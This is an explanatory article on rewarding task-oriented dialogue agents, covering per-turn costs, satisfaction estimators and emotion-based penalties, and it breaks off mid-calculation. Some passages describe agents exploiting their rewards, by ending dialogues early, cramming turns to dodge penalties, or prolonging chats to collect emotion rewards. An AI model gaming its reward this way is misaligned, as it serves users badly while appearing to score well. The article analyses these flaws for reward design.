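# Penalising user dissatisfaction in the rewards of task-oriented dialogue agents

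## How a dialogue agent learns from reward

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a program that helps a person complete a specific task through conversation, such as booking a hotel room, finding a bus or reserving a table. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for how things went, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. The usual reward adds points for completing the task and subtracts a small fixed amount for every exchange. Neither part depends on how the user feels about the conversation, so some researchers add a penalty for each exchange that leaves the user dissatisfied. How much this penalty can improve the agent depends on what the agent already learns from the usual reward.

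### A hotel booking in the terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose a user wants a cheap room in the city centre on Friday. The agent asks about the area, the price and the night, and she answers each question before it asks the next. It then books a room that fits and gives her the reference number, and she thanks it and leaves. This dialogue has four turns, where a *turn* is a system utterance and the user's reply.

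The *state* is the agent's summary of the dialogue so far. After two turns it holds the area (centre) and the price (cheap), with the night still missing. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as asking for the night, confirming the price or making the booking. The *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent picks its next action or utterance from the state. Each turn brings a reward, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the dialogue. Many designers also use a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come:

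return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, a reward counts in full no matter when it arrives. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022) state this goal formally in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

Learning from reward takes a great many dialogues, and few people will hold thousands of conversations with an untrained agent. Researchers therefore usually write a *user simulator*, a program that plays the user. A common design picks a random goal at the start, such as somewhere cheap in the centre on Friday, and hides it from the agent. It also keeps a list of what the simulated user still has to say or ask. Because the simulator holds the goal, it is trivial to check whether the agent met it, whereas real users seldom provide a list of what they wanted.

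### The standard reward and its arithmetic

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, trained an agent to give bus information. Their baseline reward is typical: +20 when the dialogue succeeds, −10 when it fails, and −1 for every turn before the last. Most work in the field uses a reward of this form, according to Kwan and colleagues, though the numbers vary. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017), for instance, sets the total at 20 for success minus the number of turns, so the last turn also loses a point and failure has no separate penalty.

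On Shi and Yu's numbers the hotel booking earns −1, −1, −1 and +20, a return of 17 without discounting. A booking that succeeds only at the tenth turn earns nine times −1 and then +20, which is 11. Shi and Yu in fact discount with γ = 0.9, and this widens the gap a good deal. A success at turn *n* then returns

30 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 10,

or 11.87 for the four-turn booking and 1.62 for the ten-turn one. Discounting hurries the agent even if the designer drops the per-turn cost altogether, since +20 at the fourth turn is worth 14.58 and at the tenth only 7.75. (With γ = 0.99, the benchmark's setting, the figures are 19.41 and 18.27, so the effect nearly disappears.)

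Success is worth 30 points more than failure, and each further question subtracts 1 point. If we again ignore discounting, a question increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than one in thirty, about 3.3 percentage points. Asking for something the user has already supplied usually doesn't raise that chance, so a well-trained agent will drop the question. The per-turn penalty therefore removes some irritation indirectly, but it subtracts the same one point for a turn that annoys the user and for one she finds reasonable.

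### Can the per-turn cost end a dialogue too early?

In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) argue that a constant penalty per turn can teach an agent to end the dialogue before it has completed the task properly. Their example is a user who asks for a cheap five-star hotel where none exists. The agent should offer an alternative and wait for an answer, because booking a three-star room immediately would save a turn but serve the user badly.

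Takanobu and colleagues report results for agents that talked to a simulator about tasks spanning several domains, such as restaurants and trains. One agent, GP-MBCM, splits its policy into a committee of specialists for the different domains. It averaged 2.99 turns and succeeded in 28.9% of dialogues, while the human conversations in the same data averaged 7.37 turns with 75.0% success. Takanobu and colleagues observed that GP-MBCM packed many pieces of information into each turn to avoid the per-turn penalty, and they blame the handcrafted reward.

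That diagnosis is only partly convincing. Two other agents, trained with the PPO and ACER algorithms, had the same handcrafted reward and averaged 9.83 and 10.49 turns per dialogue, more than the humans did. The reward also favoured asking useful questions. It was 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn, so an extra question increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of success by even one percentage point. An agent that stops after three turns with this reward has learned badly, and the learning algorithm must be partly responsible.

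The worry still has a real basis. Without discounting, on Shi and Yu's numbers, a dialogue that fails at the second turn returns −11 and one that fails at the fifteenth returns −24. Early in training, when nearly every dialogue fails, failing quickly therefore earns a higher return than failing slowly, and an agent may settle into giving up before it has discovered the reward for success. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, failing quickly has no advantage, because a failure returns exactly −10 at whatever turn it comes.

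### Credit assignment

The agent receives the +20 only once, at the end of the dialogue, so it has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. This is the *credit assignment* problem. The −1 per turn doesn't help, because it is the same whatever the agent did.

Say the agent asks about the price twice and still books the right room. A policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them, will reinforce the pointless second question along with the useful ones. Only over many dialogues, some with the repetition and some without, does the average reveal that the repetition cost a point. Other methods learn a value Q for each action in each state, according to the rule

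Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state),

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. Here the +20 has to work its way back from the last turn to the first through repeated updates. And an untrained agent rarely succeeds at all, so it has few examples of the +20 to learn from. Kwan and colleagues count this sparseness among the reasons why dialogue agents learn so inefficiently.

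An experiment by Takanobu and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of timing. They trained one agent with a reward, estimated from human conversations, that scores every turn. They trained a second agent with the same turn-by-turn rewards, but added them up and gave the total at the last turn. The first agent succeeded in 86.5% of dialogues and the second in 76.4%, and their conversations were about the same length. The rewards measured resemblance to human behaviour, not users' feelings, so the result supports giving feedback at every turn but isn't specific evidence for a dissatisfaction penalty.

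Besides making learning slow, the standard reward ignores the user's annoyance, which no amount of training would fix. Shi and Yu give a simulated dialogue in which the user names a departure point and a time, and the agent then asks for the time again. "You already knew that!" the user replies. The agent goes on to ask for the destination, looks up the route and reports that no bus matches, which counts as success because it has handled the request. The total reward is 17, the same as for the courteous hotel booking.

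The standard reward does give the agent a reason to drop the repeated question, since the total would be 18 without it. But it gives the agent no reason to fix irritations that don't add a turn, such as brusque wording or a necessary question phrased confusingly, because any two successful four-turn dialogues score the same.

### How user satisfaction entered the reward

NJFun was an early experimental telephone service from AT&T that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2002, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) trained it on real callers. It received a reward only at the end of each dialogue, +1 if it had searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time of day, and −1 if it had not. The system learned when to ask open or narrow questions and when to confirm what it had heard.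 Because they had only 311 training dialogues, the researchers reduced the state to seven variables.

The learned policy completed 64% of tasks, compared with 52% for the random choices NJFun made during training (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Callers' average rating fell from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), and their willingness to use the system regularly fell from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. Neither drop was statistically significant. With 21 test callers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but nothing in it suggests that a higher completion rate made people happier.

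A method for bringing satisfaction into the calculation already existed by then. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, took up an earlier comparison of two train-timetable agents. One of them confirmed each item explicitly. It succeeded more often than its rival, but its dialogues ran about twice as long, and the comparison offered no way to decide which of the two mattered more. The PARADISE framework settles such questions by asking users. Researchers collect dialogues, have the users rate their satisfaction, and fit a linear regression, in outline

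satisfaction ≈ α × task success − w₁ × cost₁ − w₂ × cost₂ − …,

in which the costs are measurable things such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. Task success enters as κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of items that the dialogues got right and P(E) the share that chance alone would give. The fitted weights then show how much each ingredient counts with users. When researchers applied the method to a system called TOOT, the biggest contributors were the quality of speech recognition, task success and elapsed time, in that order, as *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports. Time, the nearest thing there to what a per-turn cost charges for, came third.

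Researchers moved from measuring satisfaction to training on it with ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, first published in 2000, fitted a PARADISE function for the system and used its output as the reward at the end of each of 219 training dialogues. She argued that no simple measure was enough by itself. Making users confirm every utterance lowers their satisfaction and does not necessarily complete more tasks, while measuring only satisfaction leaves out whether the system completes the task. In a test with six new users, the learned policy did significantly better than the exploratory one.

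A PARADISE score has two weaknesses as a reward. First, it may not carry over from one group of users to another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model fitted to novices that could not predict the ratings of experienced users. Second, in ELVIS it was one number for a whole dialogue, so the credit assignment problem remained. Later researchers therefore tried to estimate satisfaction at each exchange, with each judgement depending on what has just happened and on the previous judgement. A model that makes such predictions from the dialogue so far (a *satisfaction estimator*) can supply a reward at every turn. LUSTER, the system in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), still rewards task success and efficiency over the whole dialogue, but also gives a reward at each turn based on the user's emotion.

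### Three rewards to compare

This leaves three reward designs. The first gives the agent only a *success reward*, positive or negative, at the end of the dialogue. The standard design adds a *per-turn penalty*. The third also adds a *dissatisfaction penalty*, a negative reward at any turn where there is evidence that the user is displeased. The table shows undiscounted returns calculated from Shi and Yu's numbers, with an illustrative dissatisfaction penalty of 3 per displeased turn.

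| Dialogue | Success reward only | With per-turn cost | With per-turn cost and dissatisfaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 4 turns, user content | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Success in 4 turns, user displeased at one | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Success in 10 turns, user content | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Failure in 4 turns, user content | −10 | −13 | −13 |

The first two dialogues differ only in the last column. Experiments are needed to show whether an agent learns anything useful from that difference, and at least one result is discouraging. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) compared a plain success reward with a more elaborate one that gave 0.1 for each request, subtracted 0.5 for each repetition and added a share for the tasks completed. Both improved on supervised training (imitation of example dialogues), but the plain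 reward did best, even after the researchers rescaled the elaborate one to the same range. The plain reward did give its 1 or 0 at every turn of the dialogue, whereas the standard success reward comes only at the last. Even so, the reward that did worse included a penalty for repetition, which is about the most obvious proxy for annoying the user.

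## Measuring dissatisfaction turn by turn

A designer who penalises repeated questions is guessing that they annoy users. To penalise dissatisfaction itself, the designer needs evidence of how the user feels at each turn. That evidence can range from the user's own rating to a language model's rating of the transcript, and the estimators researchers have built from it agree only moderately well with human judgements.

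### What each signal measures

The simplest way to measure dissatisfaction is to ask users. In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues asked callers "How satisfied are you with the interaction?" at the end of each call and took answers on a six-point scale. A rating after every turn would show exactly where things went wrong, but Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service* that constant requests for feedback would spoil the experience.

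Inferring dissatisfaction from behaviour requires no extra effort from the user. A caller who talks over the system, asks it to repeat itself or starts the task again may well be annoyed. These behaviours are only loosely linked to annoyance, though, since a daily user may interrupt because she already knows the question.

Other signals depend on an observer's judgement. A *sentiment* label records whether the user seems negative, neutral or positive at a turn. An *emotion* label is more specific and can also record what caused the feeling. For *interaction quality*, experts go through a recorded dialogue and, at each turn, rate the dialogue so far from 5 (satisfied) to 1 (extremely unsatisfied). Annotators cannot label every conversation, so researchers train an estimator to reproduce the labels. More recently, they have also asked large language models to judge satisfaction directly.

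### Interaction quality on a bus information line

Ultes and colleagues used 200 recorded calls (4,885 turns) to Let's Go, a telephone service that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. Three experts rated every turn, and the median rating became the turn's label. Ultes and colleagues chose experts because users' ratings of their own dialogues vary so much.

The estimator is a support vector machine with 16 input features. Some describe the current exchange, such as whether speech recognition succeeded, the recogniser's confidence score, and whether the system has just repeated its previous question. The rest are counts and averages of the same things over the last three exchanges or the whole call. None of the features capture the conversation's content, so the same estimator can score conversations about buses or hotels.

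The researchers measured accuracy by *unweighted average recall*, which is the share of turns the estimator labelled correctly, calculated separately for each of the five ratings and then averaged. Random guessing would score 0.20. The estimator scored 0.55, while humans score 0.69 on the same task. If a neighbouring rating also counts as correct, the estimator's accuracy is 0.89. Ultes and colleagues argue that an error of one point matters little for a reward. That seems generous, because in the reward they built, one point of interaction quality counts as much as the penalty for five turns.

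The figure of 0.55 was also too high. Each training example contains everything from the start of a call up to some turn, so the examples for the tenth and eleventh turns of one call are nearly identical. In earlier tests, one could be in the training data and the other in the test data. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, found that some neural networks scored 0.78 on such a test, well above the human score of 0.69, because they could memorise calls. When he put all the examples from each call in either the training data or the test data, the original estimator's score fell to 0.44, or 0.86 if neighbouring ratings counted as correct. His best network, which reads the exchanges in sequence and learns how much weight to give each, scored 0.54 and 0.94 on this stricter test.

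These estimators need details from the speech recogniser, which commercial services often don't release and text chatbots don't have. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, therefore trained a network on the words alone, using 400 Let's Go calls, and matched the accuracy of Ultes's network (0.55, again with no call split between training and test data). Because the network learned the vocabulary of bus enquiries, its scores are unreliable for other conversations. In a preliminary test, a restaurant-finding agent trained on its scores succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the ordinary success reward.

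An interaction quality rating covers the dialogue so far, whichever estimator produces it. A bad mistake at the third turn can therefore keep the rating low at the fourth and fifth, even if the agent has done nothing else wrong. Penalising every low rating would penalise the agent several times for one mistake. The change in the rating from one turn to the next is probably a better basis for a penalty.

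### Sentiment from voice, words and behaviour

Shi and Yu estimated the user's sentiment at each turn, also from calls about buses. They annotated 50 dialogues with 517 turns, labelling 254 turns neutral, 253 negative and 10 positive. People rarely show excitement towards an automated phone line. With so few positive examples, the detector could in practice learn only to separate negative turns from the rest, which is enough to penalise dissatisfaction but not to reward positive sentiment.

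The annotators could see the whole dialogue history and were told to judge the user's behaviour and ignore the system's performance. Two people both labelled 37 audio files, and their agreement was κ = 0.74, on the same chance-corrected scale as in PARADISE (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect).

The detector combines three groups of features:

- 20 acoustic measurements, which an automatic procedure selected from 1,584 measurements such as pitch and volume
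- 164 features that represent the words
- eight counts of behaviour, namely interruptions, button presses, repetitions and restarts, each at the current turn and in total so far

Callers could press a button for yes or no, and Shi and Yu reasoned that people resort to buttons when the system keeps mishearing them. Of the eight counts, the total number of interruptions so far was the most useful, and whether the user was starting over at that turn was the least useful.

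Shi and Yu report accuracy as an F1 score. *Precision* is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The eight behaviour counts alone scored 0.596, sound alone 0.635 and words alone 0.664. All three together scored highest, with an average of 0.686 over 20 runs. Sound and words together scored 0.647, less than words alone, and Shi and Yu suspect that noise in the acoustic features caused this.

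Combining everything gives only a modest gain, and the test set had just 100 turns. About half of the annotated turns were negative, so the results give little evidence of how the detector would behave with a good agent, whose users are seldom displeased.

### Seven emotions and their causes

A user who writes that she has just been robbed and needs the police is upset, but the agent has done nothing wrong. A sentiment detector would still label her turn negative. *EmoWOZ* (Feng, Lubis and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by labelling each emotion according to what caused it (the agent, the user or an outside event), whether it is positive or negative, and whether the user expresses it politely.

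EmoWOZ contains more than 83,000 labelled user turns. Most come from MultiWOZ, a collection of typed conversations in which a person played the agent. Feng and colleagues added about 1,000 conversations with a machine that was still learning. The table shows how often each label occurs.

| Label | Feeling | Share of user turns with a human operator | Share with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None evident | 71.9% | 59.8% |
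| Satisfied | Positive, about the agent | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Dissatisfied | Negative, about the agent, polite | 1.3% | 34.8% |
| Abusive | Negative, about the agent, impolite | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Apologetic | Negative, about the user's own conduct | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Excited | Positive, about an event | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Fearful | Negative, about an event | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Only the dissatisfied and abusive labels are evidence that the agent did badly. In dialogues with human operators, apologetic and fearful turns together outnumber dissatisfied and abusive ones, so penalising all negative sentiment would mostly penalise turns where the agent was not at fault.

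Three crowd workers labelled each turn, and their overall agreement was κ = 0.602. Agreement was lower for conversations with a machine (0.465) than for those with a human operator (0.611). Feng and colleagues explain that people express less emotion when they know a machine won't react to it, so annotators have to infer annoyance from repetitions and misunderstandings. The workers seldom confused dissatisfied turns with abusive ones. They usually disagreed about whether a turn was dissatisfied or neutral, the distinction that a penalty for dissatisfaction depends on.

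Automatic recognisers have the same difficulty. One given only the current user turn reached an F1 of 35.1 out of 100 on dissatisfied turns, while a similar one also given the earlier dialogue reached 61.7. For satisfied turns the history made almost no difference (88.8 and 89.1), presumably because "thank you" means the same in any context. Even with the history, some complaints are too mild to detect. In one example, a user asks for a taxi that leaves by 9:15, and the agent asks when she would like to arrive. She replies, "I just mentioned that I would like to leave by 9:15 please." All five recognisers that Feng and colleagues tried classified this reply as neutral.

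Feng, Lubis and colleagues (2023), in *From Chatter to Matter*, improved the recogniser by adding examples of rare emotions from other collections, giving it a record of which booking details the agent had already filled in, and penalising serious confusions (satisfied with dissatisfied) more than slight ones (satisfied with excited) in training. Its F1 for dissatisfied turns was 72.3, up from 69.7 for a retuned version of the earlier recogniser. The recogniser is useful but still makes many mistakes, and Feng and colleagues tested it against annotators' labels, not users' own reports of whether they were dissatisfied.

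### Impolite users and impolite agents

An "impolite turn" can be the user's or the agent's. A user's insult to the agent is evidence that she is dissatisfied, and EmoWOZ labels it abusive. Rudeness from the agent is a fault whether or not the user minds, so a program can score the agent's words directly, without estimating the user's feelings.

Abuse is hard to learn to recognise because EmoWOZ has only 105 abusive turns. The 2023 recogniser raised the F1 for this label from 47.0 to 69.8, mostly because of 273 extra examples that the researchers made by inserting insults from another collection into EmoWOZ conversations. The test data probably contain only about ten abusive turns, so the score is imprecise. In EmoWOZ, bluntness alone doesn't count as abuse, and curt orders without any sign of emotion are labelled neutral.

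The best-known example of scoring the agent's own politeness is Polite-RL, a model that Niu and Bansal trained to reply to lines from film scripts (*Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, 2018). They first built a classifier to estimate the probability that a sentence is polite, using requests from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had rated as polite or rude. It was right 85.0% of the time on other Wikipedia requests but only 70.2% of the time on requests from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Such a classifier may also be less accurate on hotel bookings.

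Polite-RL then learns from two sources at once. It imitates the real replies in the scripts, which keeps its language natural and relevant. It also writes a reply of its own, and the classifier's probability that this reply is polite serves as the reward R. The training loss, which the model tries to make as small as possible, is

L = L_imitation − β (R − 0.5) log p(reply),

where p(reply) is the probability that the model gives to the reply it wrote, and β, which Niu and Bansal set to 2, is the weight on politeness. If the classifier gives a reply a score of 0.9, the factor R − 0.5 is +0.4 and training makes the reply more likely. If the score is 0.2, the factor is −0.3 and training makes it less likely.

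Two people rated each reply to 300 film contexts on five-point scales. Average politeness rose from 3.11 for the model without the reward to 3.50 for Polite-RL. Dialogue quality rose from 3.42 to 3.54, which was not a significant difference, so there was no sign that the added politeness lowered quality.

A polite reply can be useless. A cruder system in the same experiment answered everything with one of ten stock phrases such as "no problem." The classifier gave it the highest politeness score, 0.93 compared with 0.61 for Polite-RL, but people rated its dialogue quality lowest, at 2.99. A booking agent rewarded for politeness would still need a reward for finding the room. Polite-RL is therefore a good model for penalising rudeness by the agent, but it offers no evidence about whether users are satisfied.

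### Turn scores from ratings of whole conversations

Companies usually have ratings of whole conversations but not of single turns. Liang and colleagues found a way to learn turn scores from these conversation ratings. Their data were 1,294 customer-service conversations from an online shopping business, 840 labelled satisfying and 454 dissatisfying.

Their model gives each turn a positive or negative increment, and the user's satisfaction at any point is the sum of the increments so far. During training, the model scores one satisfying and one dissatisfying conversation. It receives a reward of +1 if the satisfying one has the higher total and −1 if it doesn't. For example, if the turns of the satisfying conversation get +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5 (a total of 0.8) and those of the dissatisfying one get +0.2, −0.6 and −0.3 (a total of −0.7), the reward is +1 and the model becomes more likely to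 assign similar increments in future. Over many pairs, turns that tend to occur in bad conversations should acquire negative increments.

On complete conversations, the model ranked a random satisfying one above a random dissatisfying one 85.9% of the time (an AUC of 0.859). It also outperformed the rival methods at scoring conversations several turns before they ended, and its lead grew the earlier it scored them, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a signal during the dialogue.

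But the training reward depends only on the totals. In the example above, the model could move the −0.6 from the second turn to the first and earn the same reward, although it would then attribute the dissatisfaction to the wrong action. Liang and colleagues had no turn ratings to test for this. They also found that removing the user's intent, meaning roughly what the customer had come about, lowered the AUC to 0.783, while removing the text of the conversation lowered it only to 0.826. Customers with certain problems are probably unhappy whatever the agent does. Knowing this helps decide who should speak to a human, which was the purpose of the system, but using it as a penalty would partly punish the agent for the customers it happened to get.

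### Language models as judges

A large language model needs little or no special training to rate a user's satisfaction from a transcript, so it is the easiest estimator to set up. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that its ratings are not yet a good substitute for knowing the user.

*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) compared several satisfaction estimators on task-oriented dialogues. Simply prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a judgement gave relatively poor results, even with three worked examples. A system called PRAISE did better on most measures. It uses a language model to describe behaviour that indicates how satisfied the user is, such as thanking the assistant for an alternative suggestion, and predicts satisfaction from how well each description fits. The descriptions also let a designer see why a turn received a low score.

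A more demanding test is whether a judge agrees with the user's own ratings. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 turns that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 while planning things like trips, recipes and gifts with an assistant in Chinese. When a language model rated the turns with no information about the user, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the users' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. More elaborate instructions made little difference, and these general-purpose judges all scored between 0.13 and 0.21.

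Wang and colleagues improved on this by giving the judge a summary of how each user rates. A language model writes the summary from the user's ratings of earlier conversations on other tasks, describing what separates a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that user. The judge uses it to score the new turns, and a final step adjusts the scores so that they are distributed like the user's past ratings. The correlation rose to 0.36. F1 for detecting dissatisfied turns (those rated 3 or less) rose to 0.37, from at most 0.30 for the general-purpose judges.

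Much of the improvement in correlation may come from knowing how generously a person rates. A baseline that reused the same user's past ratings, with no language model as judge, reached a correlation of 0.33. But its F1 for detecting dissatisfied turns was only 0.24, so the judge does help with that task. Still, the judge's F1 of 0.37 means that most of the turns it flags are false alarms, that it misses most of the dissatisfied turns, or both. Using such a score as a penalty would add a great deal of noise to the reward.

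*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports more favourable results. Two language models and a group of people judged which dialogue in each of 175 pairs the user would find more satisfying. The models agreed with the people in 59.0% of ratings (κ = 0.337), more than the people agreed with each other (47.4%, κ = 0.189). Without ties, agreement was 76.3% between models and people and 65.1% among people.

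This doesn't contradict the poor results of Wang and colleagues. The people in this study were outside observers who guessed what the user would prefer, and they clearly found it difficult. A language model can agree with these observers as well as they agree with each other and still be wrong about the user. Choosing between two whole dialogues is also easier than finding the one turn that annoyed someone.

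### False alarms when few turns are dissatisfied

Suppose a detector catches 80% of dissatisfied turns and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which would be better than most of the estimators above. The penalty is 3 points per flagged turn. The table applies this detector to two agents, one whose users are dissatisfied as rarely as with the human operators in EmoWOZ, and one whose users are dissatisfied as often as with the learning machine.

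| Per 1,000 turns | Users rarely dissatisfied (1.3%) | Users often dissatisfied (34.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied turns | 13 | 348 |
| Correct alarms | 10 | 278 |
| False alarms | 49 | 33 |
| Average penalty per turn if detection were perfect | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Average penalty per turn with this detector | 0.18 | 0.93 |

The better agent pays more than four times what it should, and 83% of its alarms are false. The worse agent pays slightly too little. In general, if a share p of turns is dissatisfied, the detector catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

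average penalty = 3 × [f + p(r − f)].

The first term, 3f, is 0.15 here and doesn't depend on how satisfied the users are. If false alarms are spread evenly across turns, they add 0.15 to the penalty for each turn, and the remaining term still rewards the agent for upsetting fewer people, at three quarters of the intended strength. The agent would have a slightly stronger incentive to finish quickly but would otherwise learn much the same behaviour.

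False alarms that cluster on one kind of action do far more harm. If the better agent asks users to confirm details in a tenth of its turns, and all 49 false alarms fall on those confirmations, about half of the confirmations are penalised. This adds an average of 1.5 points per confirmation to the usual 1-point deduction for a turn. A confirmation is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 8.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 under the per-turn deduction alone, so the agent will drop many confirmations that users needed.

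Similar overcounting occurs in EmoWOZ. Annotators labelled 1.2% of very short user turns in the conversations with human operators as dissatisfied, while a recogniser trained on the full collection predicted 3.0%. Even if the recogniser found every dissatisfied turn, at least 60% of the turns it flagged must have been false positives. Adding the machine conversations to its training data raised its recall for dissatisfied turns with human operators by 29.1 percentage points but lowered its precision by 22.8 points.

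Feng and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff, because an agent that overlooks a user's annoyance may make the user angrier. That is sensible when the agent uses the detector to decide when to apologise. False alarms matter more when the detector is used for a penalty, since each one teaches the agent to avoid something that did no harm. The problem also grows as training succeeds. As the agent learns to upset fewer people, dissatisfied turns become rarer and a larger share of the alarms is false. By the end of training, most alarms may be false even if the detector looked accurate on the early conversations.

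## Writing the penalty into the reward

An estimate of the user's mood affects training only when it is part of the reward. Some researchers subtract points at each turn that displeases the user, others do so when the dialogue ends, and one recent system compares each reply with others the agent could have given. This choice can determine whether the agent asks a useful but tiresome question and whether it gives up on a user who is already annoyed.

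### A price for each turn's sentiment

Shi and Yu kept their rewards of +20 for success and −10 for failure, but replaced the fixed −1 for each earlier turn with

−5P(neg) − P(neu) + 10P(pos).

The three P's are the sentiment detector's probabilities that the user is negative, neutral or positive at that turn, and they add up to 1. The agent loses 1 point for a turn that is certainly neutral, as it does under the standard reward, and 5 points for one that is certainly negative. If neutral and negative each have a probability of one half, the agent loses 3 points, so the penalty is smaller when the user is less likely to be negative.

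In practice the positive term hardly matters, because the detector had almost no positive examples to learn from. In the simulation, moreover, it could use only the eight behaviour counts, which are signs of trouble rather than pleasure. With P(pos) at zero the formula reduces to

−1 − 4P(neg),

which is the usual per-turn cost plus a dissatisfaction penalty of up to 4 points.

The simulated users had no feelings to detect, so Shi and Yu used reactions from real calls. For each simulated turn, they looked for real turns where the system had done the same things the same number of times, such as asking for the destination twice. They picked one of these at random and gave the detector the behaviour counts from that turn. If all eight counts were zero, the caller had shown no obvious feeling, and the agent lost only 1 point for the turn.

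Only 36% of the simulated turns had a match in the real calls, and Shi and Yu tried three ways of handling the rest:

- The simplest version takes a random real turn, whatever its context.
- The version with a repetition penalty takes no sample for an unmatched turn. It subtracts 2.5 points if the agent has repeated a question and 1 point otherwise.
- The version with repetition and interruption penalties also subtracts a further point whenever the user interrupts.

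One of their sample dialogues uses the repetition penalty. The user says where she is. The agent asks where she wants to go (−1) and asks again after she answers (−4.01). It then asks where she is leaving from, which she already told it at the start (−2.5), asks for the time (−1) and gives its answer (+20). The total is 11.49, compared with 16 under the standard reward.

The −4.01 came from a matching real turn and implies that P(neg) was about 0.75. The −2.5 is the fixed penalty, applied because no real turn matched. The agent made the same kind of mistake both times, and the penalties differ mainly because the data happened to include a caller in one of the two situations.

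### Why satisfied turns should not earn points

If the detector recognised pleasure reliably, the +10 for positive sentiment could make a long, failed dialogue more rewarding than a short, successful one. Shi and Yu cap dialogues at 15 turns and discount with γ = 0.9. A four-turn booking that pleased the user at every turn before the last would return 41.7, while a dialogue that pleased the user for 14 turns and then failed would return 74.8.

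Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, designed their reward to prevent this. They keep the usual −1 per turn and add

b·c(e) − b,

where e is the emotion label of the user's turn, c(e) is a score for that emotion and b is a weight, which they set to 2. The labels are the seven from EmoWOZ. A satisfied turn scores +1, a dissatisfied or abusive one −1, and a neutral one 0. Emotions that the agent did not cause also score 0, so a frightened user costs the agent no more than a neutral one. An insult costs the same as a polite complaint. Success earns 80 points and failure loses 40.

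If Feng and colleagues had left out the final −b, a satisfied turn with b = 2 would earn 2 − 1 = +1, and each extra satisfied turn would raise the return. Counting per-turn rewards only for the turns before the last, a dialogue with a satisfied user would return 83 points if the booking succeeded at the fourth turn. If the agent delayed the booking until the fortieth turn, the limit that their reward values imply, the dialogue would return 119. With no turn limit and no discounting, the agent could increase its return indefinitely by prolonging the conversation while the user stayed satisfied.

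Discounting stops the agent from prolonging the conversation only if it is strong enough. One more pleasant turn gains 1 point but delays the 80 points for success, which reduces their discounted value by 80(1 − γ). That loss is 8 points when γ = 0.9, so the agent earns more by finishing the task, but only 0.8 points when γ = 0.99, so it earns more by continuing to chat.

Subtracting b shifts the emotion reward so that its maximum is zero. With b = 2, a satisfied turn lowers the agent's total reward by 1 point, a neutral turn by 3 and a dissatisfied turn by 5. Since no turn adds to the total, the agent has no incentive to prolong the dialogue.

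The shift leaves the differences between moods unchanged, but it triples the penalty for a neutral turn, from 1 point to 3, and most turns are neutral. We can estimate the effect from the human-operator conversations in EmoWOZ, where 74.8% of user turns have a label that scores 0 and 1.4% are dissatisfied or abusive. Averaged over all turns, the emotion reward at b = 2 subtracts 1.50 points for the zero-scoring labels and 0.06 for the dissatisfied and abusive ones. About 96% of the emotion penalty would therefore fall on turns where the user has no complaint about the agent. For an agent that already serves people well, the emotion reward acts mostly as a larger per-turn penalty.

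A designer could avoid this by also giving satisfied turns a score of 0 and dropping the shift. Each satisfied or neutral turn would then reduce the reward by 1 point, and each dissatisfied turn by 1 + b. The agent would still have no incentive to prolong the dialogue, but it would also have no incentive to make a neutral user satisfied.

### Two decisions under the penalty

A small change in b can reverse what the agent should do. Suppose that a booking agent has collected all the details and has an 85% chance of success. It could read them back to the user first, which would raise the chance to 90%. With Feng and colleagues' values and no discounting, success is worth 120 points more than failure, so the question is worth

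0.05 × 120 = 6 points.

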